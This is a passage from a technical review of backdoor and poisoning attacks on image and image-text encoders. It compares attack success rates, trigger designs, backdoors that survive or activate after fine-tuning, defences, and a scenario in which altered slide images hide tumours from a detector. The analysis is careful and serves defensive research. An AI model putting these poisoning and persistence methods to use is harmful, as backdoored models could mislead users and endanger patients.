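Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style encoders on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million image-caption pairs from the web. Their trigger was a checkerboard patch covering about 0.5% of the image. Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, gave the attack a 50% success rate against zero-shot classifiers. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images. Earlier attacks on labelled data that left the labels correct had to poison about 1% of the data.

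The researchers also measured the backdoor directly in the feature vectors. Two unrelated images normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but with the patch on both it rose to 0.78. They expressed this change as a score,

$$z = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}} - \bar{s}_{\text{plain}}}{\sigma_{\text{plain}}}$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{plain}}$ are the average similarities between pairs of images with and without the trigger, and $\sigma_{\text{plain}}$ is the standard deviation without it. A rise from 0.1 to 0.78 gives a score of about 5. The score takes far less computing to estimate than the attack success rate, for which the pair trained 32 models at each poisoning rate.

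Larger encoders were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in encoders with one million parameters, worked in some training runs with five million, and worked in every run with 30 million.

A backdoor that worked against a zero-shot classifier did not always work against a linear head on the same encoder. Carlini and Terzis do not explain this difference. It may arise because the poisoned pairs pull triggered images towards captions about the target class, whereas a head learns its boundaries from photographs of the class. The result matters because developers of safety-critical systems are more likely to train a head on labelled data than to rely on a zero-shot classifier. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis knew of no security-critical system that used encoders of this kind.

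"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" also tests targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger and makes the model misclassify one particular image. Three poisoned image-caption pairs in three million caused this misclassification 40% of the time. But the attacker has to choose the exact image before the encoder is trained, so the method is of little use against a camera that takes new pictures.

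### Poisoned images without captions

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) attacked image-only encoders trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They put a coloured square on about 650 images, half of the target class and 0.5% of the dataset. They then trained a classifier on clean labelled images and added the square to test images at random positions, which is closer to how a sticker would appear than BadEncoder's fixed corner.

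Saha's group counted false positives, meaning test images from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. With 50 test images per class, the highest possible count was 4,950. The table gives averages over ten target classes, each with its own trigger.

| Pre-training method | Training task | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | False positives with trigger, untampered encoder | False positives with trigger, backdoored encoder |
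|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | Match two views of an image | 49.9% | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | Match two views of an image | 60.0% | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | Match two views and similar images | 59.0% | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | Put shuffled pieces in order | 19.2% | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | Work out how far an image has been turned | 20.3% | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 64.2% | 64.6% | 13 | 82 |

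For the three methods that match views, false positives were 9% to 29% of the images from other classes. The attack's success varied widely between targets. With BYOL, there were 289 false positives when the target was "vacuum cleaner" and 3,682, or 74%, when it was "gas mask".

The attack had little effect on Jigsaw and RotNet, but these methods produced such poor encoders that switching to them would not be a practical defence. MAE looks more promising because it resisted most of the attack and had the highest accuracy. However, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of the MAE encoder and kept the other encoders frozen, so the fine-tuning may have removed some of the backdoor. They mention that either MAE itself or the fine-tuning could explain the resistance, but they did not test which was right.

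In an earlier draft, Saha and colleagues attributed the attack to random cropping. One view of a poisoned picture might contain the patch and the other only the dog, so training would link the two. For the final version, they tested this by letting the patch appear in only one of the two views. The MoCo v2 count fell from 461 to 52, so they instead attributed the attack to a cue that both views share.

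They also put the patch on a random 5% of all images. This used ten times as many poisoned images, but accuracy on triggered images fell by only about five percentage points compared with the untampered encoder. The patch was much more damaging when it appeared with a single class.

### Later attacks on image-only encoders

CTRL, from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), uses a faint change to the image's frequency content as its trigger instead of a visible patch. The paper argues that self-supervised and supervised learning are about equally vulnerable to backdoors. It suggests that training an encoder to ignore small alterations, which helps against adversarial examples, may also make backdoors easier to plant.

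When Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) repeated CTRL in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, it performed less well. Across four pre-training methods, its success rate ranged from 11.2% to 22.0% on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4.7% on ImageNet-100. Removing blurring from the training augmentations raised the CIFAR-10 rates to between 40.1% and 81.1%. An attacker who only supplies data can't remove the blurring, so a developer's routine choice to include it may make a faint trigger fail.

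The same group's results give some support to the claim of equal vulnerability. When they trained ordinary supervised classifiers on Saha's poisoned images, the attack succeeded 24.8% of the time on ImageNet-100 and 80.9% on CIFAR-10. Against self-supervised encoders, it succeeded more often on ImageNet-100 (33.9% to 70.2%) but less often on CIFAR-10 (40.1% to 69.2%).

Chen and colleagues' own attack, Noisy Alignment, tries to match BadEncoder's results through data alone. Let $v$ be the feature vector of a triggered image and $u$ that of the reference input it should resemble. If $u$ has length 1, then $v$ has a part along $u$, of length $\alpha = v^\top u$, and a remainder $v_\perp$ at right angles to it. The similarity between the two vectors is

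$$\mathrm{sim}(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

The remainder comes from everything else in the picture. Suppose someone adds the trigger to a photograph of a panda, and the resulting vector has $\alpha = 0.6$ and a remainder of length 0.8. The similarity is 0.6, and the classifier may still recognise the panda. If the encoder largely ignores the panda, so that the remainder shrinks to 0.2, the similarity rises to 0.95 even though $\alpha$ is unchanged. Chen's group argue that earlier poisoning attacks increased $\alpha$ but did little to reduce the remainder.

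In Noisy Alignment, each poisoned image contains an unrelated photograph with the trigger next to a picture of the target class. Random cropping sometimes takes one view from each part, and training then pulls the two views together. Saha found that a trigger in only one view hardly works, but both views in that test still showed the target object, so the encoder could match them without using the trigger. In Noisy Alignment the triggered view doesn't contain the target object, which probably explains the difference.

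With about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment succeeded 64.8% to 97.1% of the time, depending on the pre-training method. BadEncoder reached 94.2% to 98.4%. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of clean encoders. Their attacker needs pictures of the target class and some unrelated pictures, and doesn't know the encoder's architecture or the exact training method. The attack depends on the developer using random cropping, which most methods that match views use.

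These success rates are hard to compare with earlier ones. Chen's group measured 50.9% for Saha's attack on MoCo v2, whereas Saha's counts correspond to about 9% with the same number of poisoned images. Chen's classifier was also much more accurate on ordinary images, at 67.9%, which suggests that it had more labelled training data. The choice of target class and trigger may also explain some of the gap. On CIFAR-10, Chen's group reported a poisoned share of 0.5%, but the roughly 2,500 images it poisoned are 5% of the 50,000 training images.

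The 2026 review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* traces several later lines of work to Carlini and Terzis, including attacks that optimise the trigger and attacks on training shared between several parties. Chen's group tested BLTO, an attack with an optimised trigger, and it succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the trigger also worked 80% to 90% of the time on encoders with no backdoor, because it already closely resembled the target class. Most of BLTO's effect in that test therefore came from the trigger acting as an adversarial example, which checking the training data for poison would not have prevented.

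### Poisoned captions

In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the trigger in the text. Their attacker changes only captions, has no knowledge of the model or its training, and can't be sure that the developer will collect the poisoned pairs. They argue that text triggers last better than image triggers because websites often crop or compress pictures but leave text unchanged.

In the main backdoor tests, the attacker gave pictures of boats captions about other things and added a trigger word or sentence to each caption, so that searching an image collection with a query containing the trigger would return boats. With a model trained on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, the top result was a boat for 92.66% of queries with the trigger word and 98.68% of those with the trigger sentence. Zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images was 33.43% without an attack,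 32.03% with the trigger word and 34.67% with the trigger sentence. The word-level attack used 20 pictures with five captions each, or 0.01% of the pairs.

A text trigger threatens image search more than image classification. A classifier head on a frozen image encoder never receives text, and in a zero-shot classifier the user writes the class descriptions, so an attacker would have to get the trigger into those descriptions. ToxicTextCLIP's version of targeted poisoning does affect image classification. With 35 poisoned captions per image, it made the model misclassify 23 of 24 chosen images, compared with 15 for an earlier method. As in Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, the attacker must choose the images in advance.

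### Does the share or the number matter?

Poisoning 0.01% of a dataset means poisoning 300 image-text pairs out of three million, but 40,000 out of the 400 million in CLIP's dataset. An attack on a dataset of CLIP's size takes tens of thousands of poisoned pairs if success depends on their share of the data, but a few hundred might be enough if it depends on their number.

Carlini and Terzis tested this by inserting 300 poisoned pairs into datasets of between 50,000 and three million pairs. The similarity score hardly changed, although the share of poisoned pairs fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the score stayed steady in datasets of up to one million pairs but dropped at two and three million. They concluded that a dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as it contains enough poisoned examples.

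The same results would also fit if the attack needed a minimum share of the data, say 0.005%, whatever the size of the dataset. Then 300 poisoned pairs would be enough in every dataset tested. Seventy-five would be enough in a dataset of one million pairs, where they make up 0.0075%, but not in one of two million, where they make up 0.00375%. At that minimum share, an attack on 400 million pairs would take about 20,000. The largest dataset tested was less than a hundredth of that size, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker would need hundreds of poisoned pairs or tens of thousands.

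Their targeted attacks provide some evidence that success doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned pairs. Three poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 in YFCC, a dataset of 15 million, succeeded 20% of the time, even though the poisoned share was the same. YFCC may simply be harder to attack. Yao and colleagues also had weaker results on it, which they attributed to noisier data.

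Saha's experiments allow a similar comparison for image-only training. In ImageNet-100, about 1,300 poisoned pictures made up 1% of the data and led to an average of 1,683 false positives, or 34% of the images from other classes. In the full ImageNet, poisoning every picture of one class also took about 1,300 pictures, but these were only 0.1% of the data. The classifier then gave the target label, "Rottweiler", to 1,013 triggered images, about 2% of the test set. The 2% figure understates the backdoor's effect because it counts only Rottweiler, while the five labels with the most false positives were all dog breeds. The ImageNet-100 result is also an average over ten targets, whereas the full ImageNet result is for a single target.

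The attack weakened as Saha's group reduced the number of poisoned pictures in ImageNet-100. It had almost no effect when poisoned pictures made up 0.05% of the dataset, which was about 65 pictures, or 5% of the target class. Because the dataset stayed the same size, the number of poisoned pictures, their share of the dataset and their share of the class all fell together, so the results don't show which one mattered. The share of the class could be important on the open web, where ordinary photographs of stop signs would far outnumber any that an attacker could add.

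### Getting poisoned examples into a web-scale dataset

These studies all put the poisoned examples directly into the training set, so they don't measure how many would survive collection and filtering. Carlini and Terzis argue that anyone who can post images online could carry out their attack. Saha and colleagues add that several attackers could work together to publish more poisoned images.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, first appeared in 2023 and examines the collection stage. Yao's group cite it as evidence that inserting examples into web-scale datasets can be effective and cheap. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses instead of stored pictures, so the picture a developer downloads may differ from the one the dataset's compilers saw. Publishing a checksum for each picture lets the developer detect a later change,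 but it doesn't help if the picture contained a trigger from the start.

Curation offers limited protection. Carlini and Terzis note that developers designed automated cleaning to remove duplicates and obvious errors, not to stop attackers, who can vary their examples enough to get through. According to Saha's group, having people inspect every image would take about as much work as labelling the dataset, which would defeat the purpose of training without labels. A filter that removes images with mismatched captions could catch pairs like those of Carlini and Terzis, but it would be less useful against Saha's attack, where each poisoned image is a real picture of the target class with a small patch on it.

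### Defences during pre-training

Three defences for image-text training try to stop the encoder from learning false pairings. RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions and matches each image with the one that fits it best, so a triggered photograph of a dog is likely to get a caption about a dog. SafeCLIP sorts the pairs into safe and risky sets and trains the encoder to match images with captions only on the safe set. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced OTCCLIP, which picks new captions as RoCLIP does, but by comparing small regions of the image with individual words.

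OTCCLIP finds the match between regions and words that has the lowest total cost,

$$\min_{T} \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\, C_{uv}$$

where $C_{uv}$ is 1 minus the similarity between region $u$ and word $v$, and $T_{uv}$ is the weight that the match gives to that combination. The weights must add up to a fixed total for each region and each word, so a caption can't score well by fitting only one part of the image. An additional term makes the calculation faster.

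Zhang's group tested the three defences on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, of which 0.5% were poisoned. The accuracy figures are averages over ten classification tasks.

| Measure | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, visible patch | 93.25% | 11.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, faint pattern over the image | 99.30% | 23.71% | 5.47% | 0.3% |
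| Attack success rate, slight warping | 97.42% | 26.27% | 3.43% | 0% |
| Success of targeted poisoning | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Zero-shot accuracy | 10.35% | 9.29% | 11.75% | 13.11% |
| Accuracy with a linear head | 48.75% | 54.68% | 51.32% | 56.73% |

With OTCCLIP, targeted poisoning still succeeded 6.25% of the time on another dataset, MSCOCO, although the paper's text gives the rate as 0% throughout.

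In the table, only RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy falls, by about one percentage point. OTCCLIP's gains may not come from removing the poison, because it also adds training objectives that improve the features. When Zhang and colleagues left out the objective that aligns regions with words, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 10.5% to 9.7%, almost the same as the 9.6% without any defence. OTCCLIP also needs more computation, which they say could limit its use on large datasets. They report that SafeCLIP loses clean data, treating more than 70% of the clean pairs as risky at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

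RoCLIP and SafeCLIP were much less effective against poisoned captions. With no defence, ToxicTextCLIP's trigger sentence made a boat the top result for 98.68% of queries. Training with RoCLIP reduced this to 91.15%, and training with SafeCLIP reduced it to 60.96%. Yao's group did not test OTCCLIP.

Developers of image-only encoders can defend against poisoned images by changing how training crops them. Chen and colleagues required each crop to cover at least 80% of the image, which makes it hard for one view to show only the triggered part of a poisoned picture. The success rate of the Noisy Alignment attack fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 66.1% to 42.9%. Removing random cropping altogether reduced accuracy to 36.1%.

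Distillation reduces accuracy less but requires clean images. Saha and colleagues trained a new encoder to reproduce the similarities that the backdoored one computed between clean images, so the new encoder was never trained on the trigger. With a clean set a quarter the size of ImageNet-100, false positives fell from 1,683 to 38 and accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a clean set 5% of the size of ImageNet-100, accuracy fell to 32.1%. A developer could also train an encoder directly on the clean images and avoid the suspect data. In an earlier draft, Saha and colleagues used more labelled data for the classifier and got 57.2% accuracy this way with a quarter of the images, compared with 61.7% for distillation.

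## Whether the backdoor survives retraining, tested on tumour detection

A hospital that downloads an encoder cannot control how the pre-training images were cropped or filtered, but it can retrain all of the encoder's weights on its own clean slides. Many developers of tumour detectors would do this anyway, because microscope images of stained tissue look little like the photographs used to train most public encoders. If this full fine-tuning reliably erased backdoors, these users would be safe from them without having to check the encoder.

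### Why retraining often erases a backdoor

Full fine-tuning removes a backdoor only as a side effect. Training on clean images never penalises the encoder for responding to the trigger. But the weights that produce this response also help to process ordinary images, and the response can fade as training changes those weights to suit the new task.

According to Jin and colleagues, the latent backdoor's success rate dropped from 99% to 0% when the user updated all layers, including those the attack needs frozen. NeuBA also needs part of the encoder to stay frozen.

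Two other attacks try to make the user's own training strengthen the backdoor. Hibernated Backdoor (2022) prepares the encoder so that weight changes that improve accuracy on clean images also increase the response to the trigger. In Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB, 2025), originally an attack on language models, the attacker simulates fine-tuning while planting the backdoor and adjusts the weights so that the backdoor becomes active after the user fine-tunes the model. Jin's group tested both attacks on images and argues that both assume the user's task closely resembles the pre-training task.

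How severely retraining tests a backdoor depends partly on how far it moves the weights. In gradient descent, each training step moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the total distance, which for a short run is approximately

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \lesssim \eta\, T\, \gamma$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the downloaded weights, $\theta_T$ the weights after $T$ steps, $\eta$ the step size, and $\gamma$ the steepness of the user's loss at the start. A user who trains briefly, in small steps, on a task that already suits the encoder can't move the weights far. The limit covers only how far the weights move, and the group say it doesn't explain how fine-tuning activates a backdoor.

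### Light fine-tuning of CLIP

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes a backdoor that largely survived retraining. The attack, BadVision, tampers with the image encoder of a vision-language model so that the model describes any triggered picture as if it were a target image chosen by the attacker. Liu and Zhang fine-tuned a backdoored CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean Flickr photographs for three epochs. The attack success rate fell from 100% to an average of 94.17%, and the average similarity between the feature vectors of triggered images and that of the target image fell from 0.85 to 0.79.

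This was a much milder test than the one that erased the latent backdoor. CLIP had already learned from a vast number of internet pictures, so training on 30,000 more everyday photographs required little change to its features. Retraining the same encoder on a hospital's tissue slides would require much larger changes.

The two tests also measure success differently. Liu and Zhang counted a success when the model's caption mentioned the main content of the target image, such as a cat lying on a carpet. No user trained a classifier head with new classes, so no new decision boundary could separate the triggered images from the target image. A caption can also still mention a cat after the feature vector has drifted somewhat.

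The trigger itself may also help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. BadVision starts by finding a faint pattern that already pulls the clean encoder's output towards the target image, much as TransTroj does. A comparable pattern raised the similarity on untampered CLIP from about 0.29 to 0.55 for one set of test images. The tampering then needs to change the encoder less, which leaves less for fine-tuning to undo. The 94.17% result therefore shows that clean fine-tuning does not guarantee safety, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a tumour detector.

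### An attacker who plans for the user's training

Poison-then-Hide, the attack that Jin and colleagues developed in a project led from MIT, is aimed at a user who retrains everything on a very different kind of image. Write $\theta$ for the weights that the attacker releases and $A(\theta)$ for the weights after the user's fine-tuning. The attacker wants the resulting classifier $c_{A(\theta)}$ to satisfy

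$$c_{A(\theta)}(x \oplus e) = y^*$$

In BadEncoder, the attacker can check the equivalent condition directly, because the user will run the released encoder unchanged. In Poison-then-Hide, the condition applies to weights that don't exist yet and that depend on data the attacker never sees. The attacker therefore collects similar data and fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on it to imitate the user's retraining. The attacker then uses these copies to find one faint pattern that pushes all of them towards the target class.

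The attacker then trains the encoder on the collected data to classify ordinary images correctly and assign triggered images to the target class. Additional loss terms keep the encoder close to the original so that it still performs well on its pre-training task. Finally, the attacker suppresses the backdoor so that it stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the encoder.

Jin's group call this attacker "task-conditioned" because the attack requires this advance knowledge. In the tumour experiments, the attacker's and the user's images both come from Camelyon17, a dataset of patches cut from scanned lymph-node slides of breast-cancer patients. The two sets share no images, but the paper doesn't say whether patches from the same patient could appear in both. An outside attacker might find it harder to get slides that resemble the hospital's so closely.

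The result depends heavily on keeping the two sets apart. In a separate experiment with satellite images, the researchers let the user's training data include images the attacker had poisoned, but without the trigger and with their correct labels. With no overlap, the attack succeeded 99.65% of the time. When the user had a quarter of the 919 poisoned images, the success rate averaged 46.66% and varied widely between runs. When the user had all of them, it fell to 0%. An attacker who relies on a public medical dataset therefore takes a risk, since the hospital may well train on the same one.

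The experiments used four encoders, but only DINOv2 was trained entirely without labels. The two versions of ResNet, a standard image network, were trained on labelled images. The CLIP encoder was trained first on captions and then on labelled ImageNet pictures. Most of the results therefore concern pre-trained encoders in general, and those for DINOv2 are the most relevant to self-supervised learning.

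### Learning the user's task along with the backdoor

Jin and colleagues attribute much of the attack's persistence to the encoder's training on the user's ordinary task. As they planted a backdoor for a satellite-image classifier, its success rate passed 90% while accuracy on clean images was still around 20%. They could therefore save versions of the encoder that had similarly strong backdoors but performed differently on the task. They fine-tuned each version on clean data and found that those that had performed better tended to keep more of the backdoor, with a correlation of 0.541.

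Their explanation is that the encoder learns to use the same features for the ordinary task and the backdoor. Because the user's training relies on those features, it would be less likely to overwrite them. However, a correlation of 0.541 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in success, and versions saved later in training may also differ in other ways.

An encoder's accuracy on the task before fine-tuning did not by itself ensure that its backdoor survived. An encoder with Hibernated Backdoor reached 68.12% accuracy on the satellite task before fine-tuning, but its backdoor succeeded only 12.30% of the time afterwards. The choice of trigger also mattered. When the researchers replaced their own trigger with random noise, a wave pattern or the latent backdoor's trigger, the backdoor could still reach high success rates while the attacker was training the encoder, but the user's fine-tuning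 mostly erased it.

### The hospital test

For the main medical test, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on patches from hospitals 0, 1 and 2 and tested it on hospital 3, whose images tend to be darker. The target class was "no tumour". The table gives averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the flip rate. The last column shows how many of 500 triggered tumour patches would flip at that rate.

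| Encoder | Attack | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success rate | Flip rate | Patches flipped, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Poison-then-Hide | 87.95% | 91.94% | 71.81% ± 12.26 | 359 |
| ResNet-50 | Hibernated Backdoor | 87.83% | 88.34% | 63.26% ± 16.18 | 316 |
| ResNet-50 | FAB | 85.76% | 87.75% | 58.34% ± 18.17 | 292 |
| ResNet-50 | Latent backdoor | 83.34% | 57.02% | 1.89% ± 0.72 | 9 |
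| DINOv2 | Poison-then-Hide | 99.32% | 71.54% | 40.47% ± 13.93 | 202 |
| DINOv2 | FAB | 99.30% | 51.66% | 23.15% ± 10.72 | 116 |
| DINOv2 | Hibernated Backdoor | 99.19% | 48.73% | 13.94% ± 6.38 | 70 |
| DINOv2 | Latent backdoor | 98.50% | 33.87% | 2.49% ± 0.81 | 12 |

With ResNet-50 and Poison-then-Hide, the trigger would change the classification of about 359 of the 500 tumour patches from "tumour" to "no tumour". The latent backdoor would change about nine, despite its success rate of 57.02%.

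The other figures allow a rough estimate of what happens to the 141 patches that Poison-then-Hide doesn't flip. Assume that half of the test patches are free of tumour, which fits the rest of the results. Let $t$ be the share of triggered tumour patches that the classifier labels "no tumour". Even if it gives that label to every healthy patch, the success rate requires

$$0.5 + 0.5\,t \geq 0.9194, \quad \text{so} \quad t \geq 0.839$$

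At least 419 of the 500 tumour patches are therefore classified as "no tumour" when the trigger is present. Since 359 of them are flips, the classifier must miss at least about 60 without the trigger. With an accuracy of 87.95%, it can miss at most about 120, so it still detects between 20 and 80 tumour patches despite the trigger.

A detector that misses 60 to 120 of 500 tumour patches without an attacker is a poor basis for judging a clinical product. The DINOv2 classifier is a better one because it labelled 99.32% of hospital 3's patches correctly. The attack was weaker against it but would still flip about 202 patches. Full fine-tuning left much of the backdoor in place in a detector that performs well on its test images, unlike the inaccurate sign classifiers on which BadEncoder succeeded.

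The attack was stronger on new patches of the same kind as the user's training data, where the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy was 99.15% and the attack success rate was 97.78%. Under the same assumption about healthy patches, the trigger must have flipped the prediction for at least about 94% of tumour patches (470 of 500). A hospital that tests its detector on its own slides would see excellent accuracy but be more exposed to the attack than hospital 3.

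### How much better than older attacks?

On tumour detection, Poison-then-Hide may not be much of an advance over earlier attacks. With ResNet-50 and 500 patches, the confidence interval for its flip rate runs from about 60% to 84%, which overlaps with Hibernated Backdoor's interval of 47% to 79%. On data of the same kind as the user's training set, Poison-then-Hide had a success rate of 97.78%, almost the same as FAB's 97.42% and Hibernated Backdoor's 97.33%.

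Two methods can differ even when their intervals overlap. Jin's group also compared Poison-then-Hide with its closest rival in ten matched pairs of runs on hospital 3. With ResNet-50, Poison-then-Hide's attack success rate was 3.56 percentage points higher on average, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0176). With CLIP, the advantage was 6.80 points, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0625). These tests used the attack success rate, so they don't show which attack flips more tumour patches.

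The difference between the attacks is much clearer on the satellite pictures. The attacker prepared the encoder with RESISC, a collection of aerial scenes in 45 categories, and the user fine-tuned it on UC Merced, which has 21. The target class, "parking lot", exists in both. With ResNet-50, Poison-then-Hide had a flip rate of 87.46%, compared with 17.93% for FAB, the best of the older targeted attacks. With DINOv2, the rates were 39.74% and 5.29%.

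The number of classes may explain part of this contrast. A tumour detector can give only one wrong label for a tumour patch, and that label is the attacker's target. A trigger that merely disturbs the features can therefore have a high success rate. In a classifier with 21 classes, the same disturbance could lead to any of 20 wrong labels, only one of which is the target.

Jin and colleagues also don't report the trigger's flip rate on an untampered encoder that a user has fine-tuned in the same way, so the results don't show how much the tampering contributed. They chose the trigger by testing it on rehearsal copies fine-tuned from a clean encoder, so it might work to some extent without a backdoor. The overlap experiment provides indirect evidence that it is not a strong adversarial example. The trigger's success rate fell to 0% when the user trained on all the poisoned images with correct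 labels, and a strong adversarial example would probably have kept working. But that experiment used satellite images, and a two-class tumour detector may be easier to mislead.

### When the user's images differ more

The attack largely fails when the user's images look very different from the attacker's. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor for reading house numbers, with the digit 2 as the target. After the user fine-tuned on house numbers, the flip rate was 45.22%, but it fell to 1.07% when the same classifiers were tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the flip rate was 0.04%, even though the classifier read 99.39% of them correctly. All three tests used the same ten digit classes, so a matching label is not enough for the backdoor to carry over.

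Medical images may fall on either side of this limit. Slides from two hospitals that use the same stain are probably more alike than house numbers and handwriting. An attacker who has only microscope images from another organ or staining method would face a larger gap, which the hospital test doesn't measure.

A user with far more data than the attacker was still vulnerable. On the house-number task, an attacker with 3,000 images achieved a success rate of 55.29%, although the user fine-tuned on about 200 times as many. An attacker with 73,000 images did no better, at 51.79%. Poison-then-Hide also had no real advantage on this task in the main comparison, where its success rate was 54.10%, compared with 53.81% for Hibernated Backdoor and 52.33% for FAB.

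Random noise can weaken the trigger. When Jin's group added it to the UC Merced pictures, a small amount had little effect. Stronger noise reduced the attack's success rate from 93.88% to 36.27%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.50% to 74.13%. A hospital could not use noise that strong as a defence without making its detector much worse.

### What a missed tumour patch would mean for a patient

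Jin and colleagues chose "no tumour" as the target class because underdiagnosis can delay screening and treatment. A false "no tumour" result gives a doctor no reason to look again. A false report of a tumour is also harmful, but the doctor can examine the finding and perhaps reject it.

The attacker also needs a way to put the trigger into the slide image. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole patch, so a mark on the glass or a change in the staining would not reproduce it. Someone would have to alter the digital file after scanning and before the classifier reads it. An employee with access to the image archive, a supplier of scanning software, an outside laboratory that sends in scans or an intruder on the hospital's network could do this, but patients normally could not.

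A person in that position could already do serious damage by swapping two patients' files or deleting a scan. The backdoor would make the damage harder to notice, because the slide would still look like the right patient's tissue. The attacker would also not need access to the classifier or its retrained weights. An adversarial example could have a similar effect, but without those weights the attacker would have to compute it for a classifier they can't inspect.

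Even with access to the file, the attacker would have practical problems that the experiments don't cover. The software divides a scanned slide into much smaller patches before classification. The researchers added the trigger to individual patches, so it always lined up with the classifier's input. An attacker who alters the whole slide would have to know or guess where the software divides it. File compression or a change of scale might also weaken the trigger.

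The effect on a diagnosis also depends on the size of the tumour. If a large tumour covered 500 patches, the classifier would still detect 20 to 80 of them, based on the estimate for ResNet-50, and a system that raises an alarm after a few positive patches would probably flag the slide. If a small tumour covered only ten patches, the classifier would detect 0.4 to 1.6 of them on average, and the slide might well pass as healthy. The danger is therefore greatest for small tumours, which are also the easiest for a person to overlook. Neighbouring patches look alike, so the trigger might hide all of a tumour in one slide and almost none of it in another.

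*Poison-then-Hide* did not measure the backdoor's effect on whole slides or patients, and none of its tests included a pathologist. If a pathologist examines every slide regardless of the classifier's output, the pathologist loses the classifier's help but still makes the diagnosis. The risk is higher if the hospital uses the classifier to decide which slides a pathologist examines first, or whether anyone examines them at all.

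### Backdoors that appear after lighter adaptation

Many users adapt large encoders with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In a single run on house numbers, Jin and colleagues found that Poison-then-Hide succeeded 54.98% of the time after LoRA, about the same as after full fine-tuning.

*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is inactive in the released model and becomes active when a user fine-tunes it. The attacker simulates a few steps of a user's training on ImageNet pictures and adjusts the released weights and the trigger together so that the backdoor works after those steps. The researchers adapted the model with LoRA to five other image datasets, including food, flowers and pets. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time before adaptation and between 99.16% and 99.67% of the time afterwards.

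LoRA did weaken simpler backdoors in the same experiments. The success rate of a backdoor planted with the 2017 method of Gu's group fell from 91.16% to 4.49% on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, and from 97.92% to 63.58% on pictures of places. Light adaptation can nearly erase an ordinary backdoor but hardly weaken one designed to survive it.

Li and colleagues claim that their attacker, unlike the one in Poison-then-Hide, needs no prior knowledge of the user's task. But the user's classifier still needs a class for the target concept, because the method, like TransTroj, relies on that concept having similar features in different datasets. All five collections, like ImageNet, consist of everyday photographs, and the main comparison uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. That comparison gives no evidence that an attacker with only ImageNet pictures could target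 "no tumour" in a fully retrained detector.

With a visual prompt, the user leaves the network unchanged, learns a border of pixels to place around every input image, and assigns each new class to one of the network's original output classes. In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor designed to respond only when an image has both the learned border and the trigger. The attacker repeatedly trains a border as the user would, then alters the network to respond to the trigger in images with that border.

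With ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack succeeded 98.66% of the time, compared with 12.44% for the same trigger on an untampered network. The backdoored network was also much more accurate, at 91.04% compared with 51.58%, because the attacker had trained it on the user's task, as in Poison-then-Hide. Few developers of safety-critical systems would accept the 51.58% accuracy that a visual prompt achieved on the untampered network.

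The evidence that the trigger does nothing without the prompt is doubtful. Yang and colleagues report that the tampered ResNet-50 misclassified 24.16% of triggered ImageNet pictures, exactly the same share as the clean network. But in their main results, they report that the tampered network was 72.03% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, an error rate of 27.97%. A white square in the corner should not make pictures easier to recognise, so they may have tested the clean network twice by mistake.

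BadBone requires the attacker to know the task and the user to follow the attacker's assignment of new classes to old ones. Yang's group argue that a user with little expertise would probably follow it if the provider recommended it. When they prepared the attack with faces instead of objects, it still succeeded 79.26% of the time on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell to 11.50%. This is barely better than guessing among ten classes, so a user would reject the network. They tested networks trained on labelled ImageNet pictures or Instagram images and left CLIP to future work.

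BAPLe and BAPLe++, two attacks on medical image models, also involve prompts but have a different threat model. The attacker supplies the learned prompt or poisons the data the user adapts the model with, so the encoder can be clean. A hospital could prevent such an attack by learning its own prompt from data it controls. That would not remove a backdoor planted by BadBone or *Dormant Backdoor*, which the hospital's honest training activates.

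## Encoders used in identity checks on faces and radio devices

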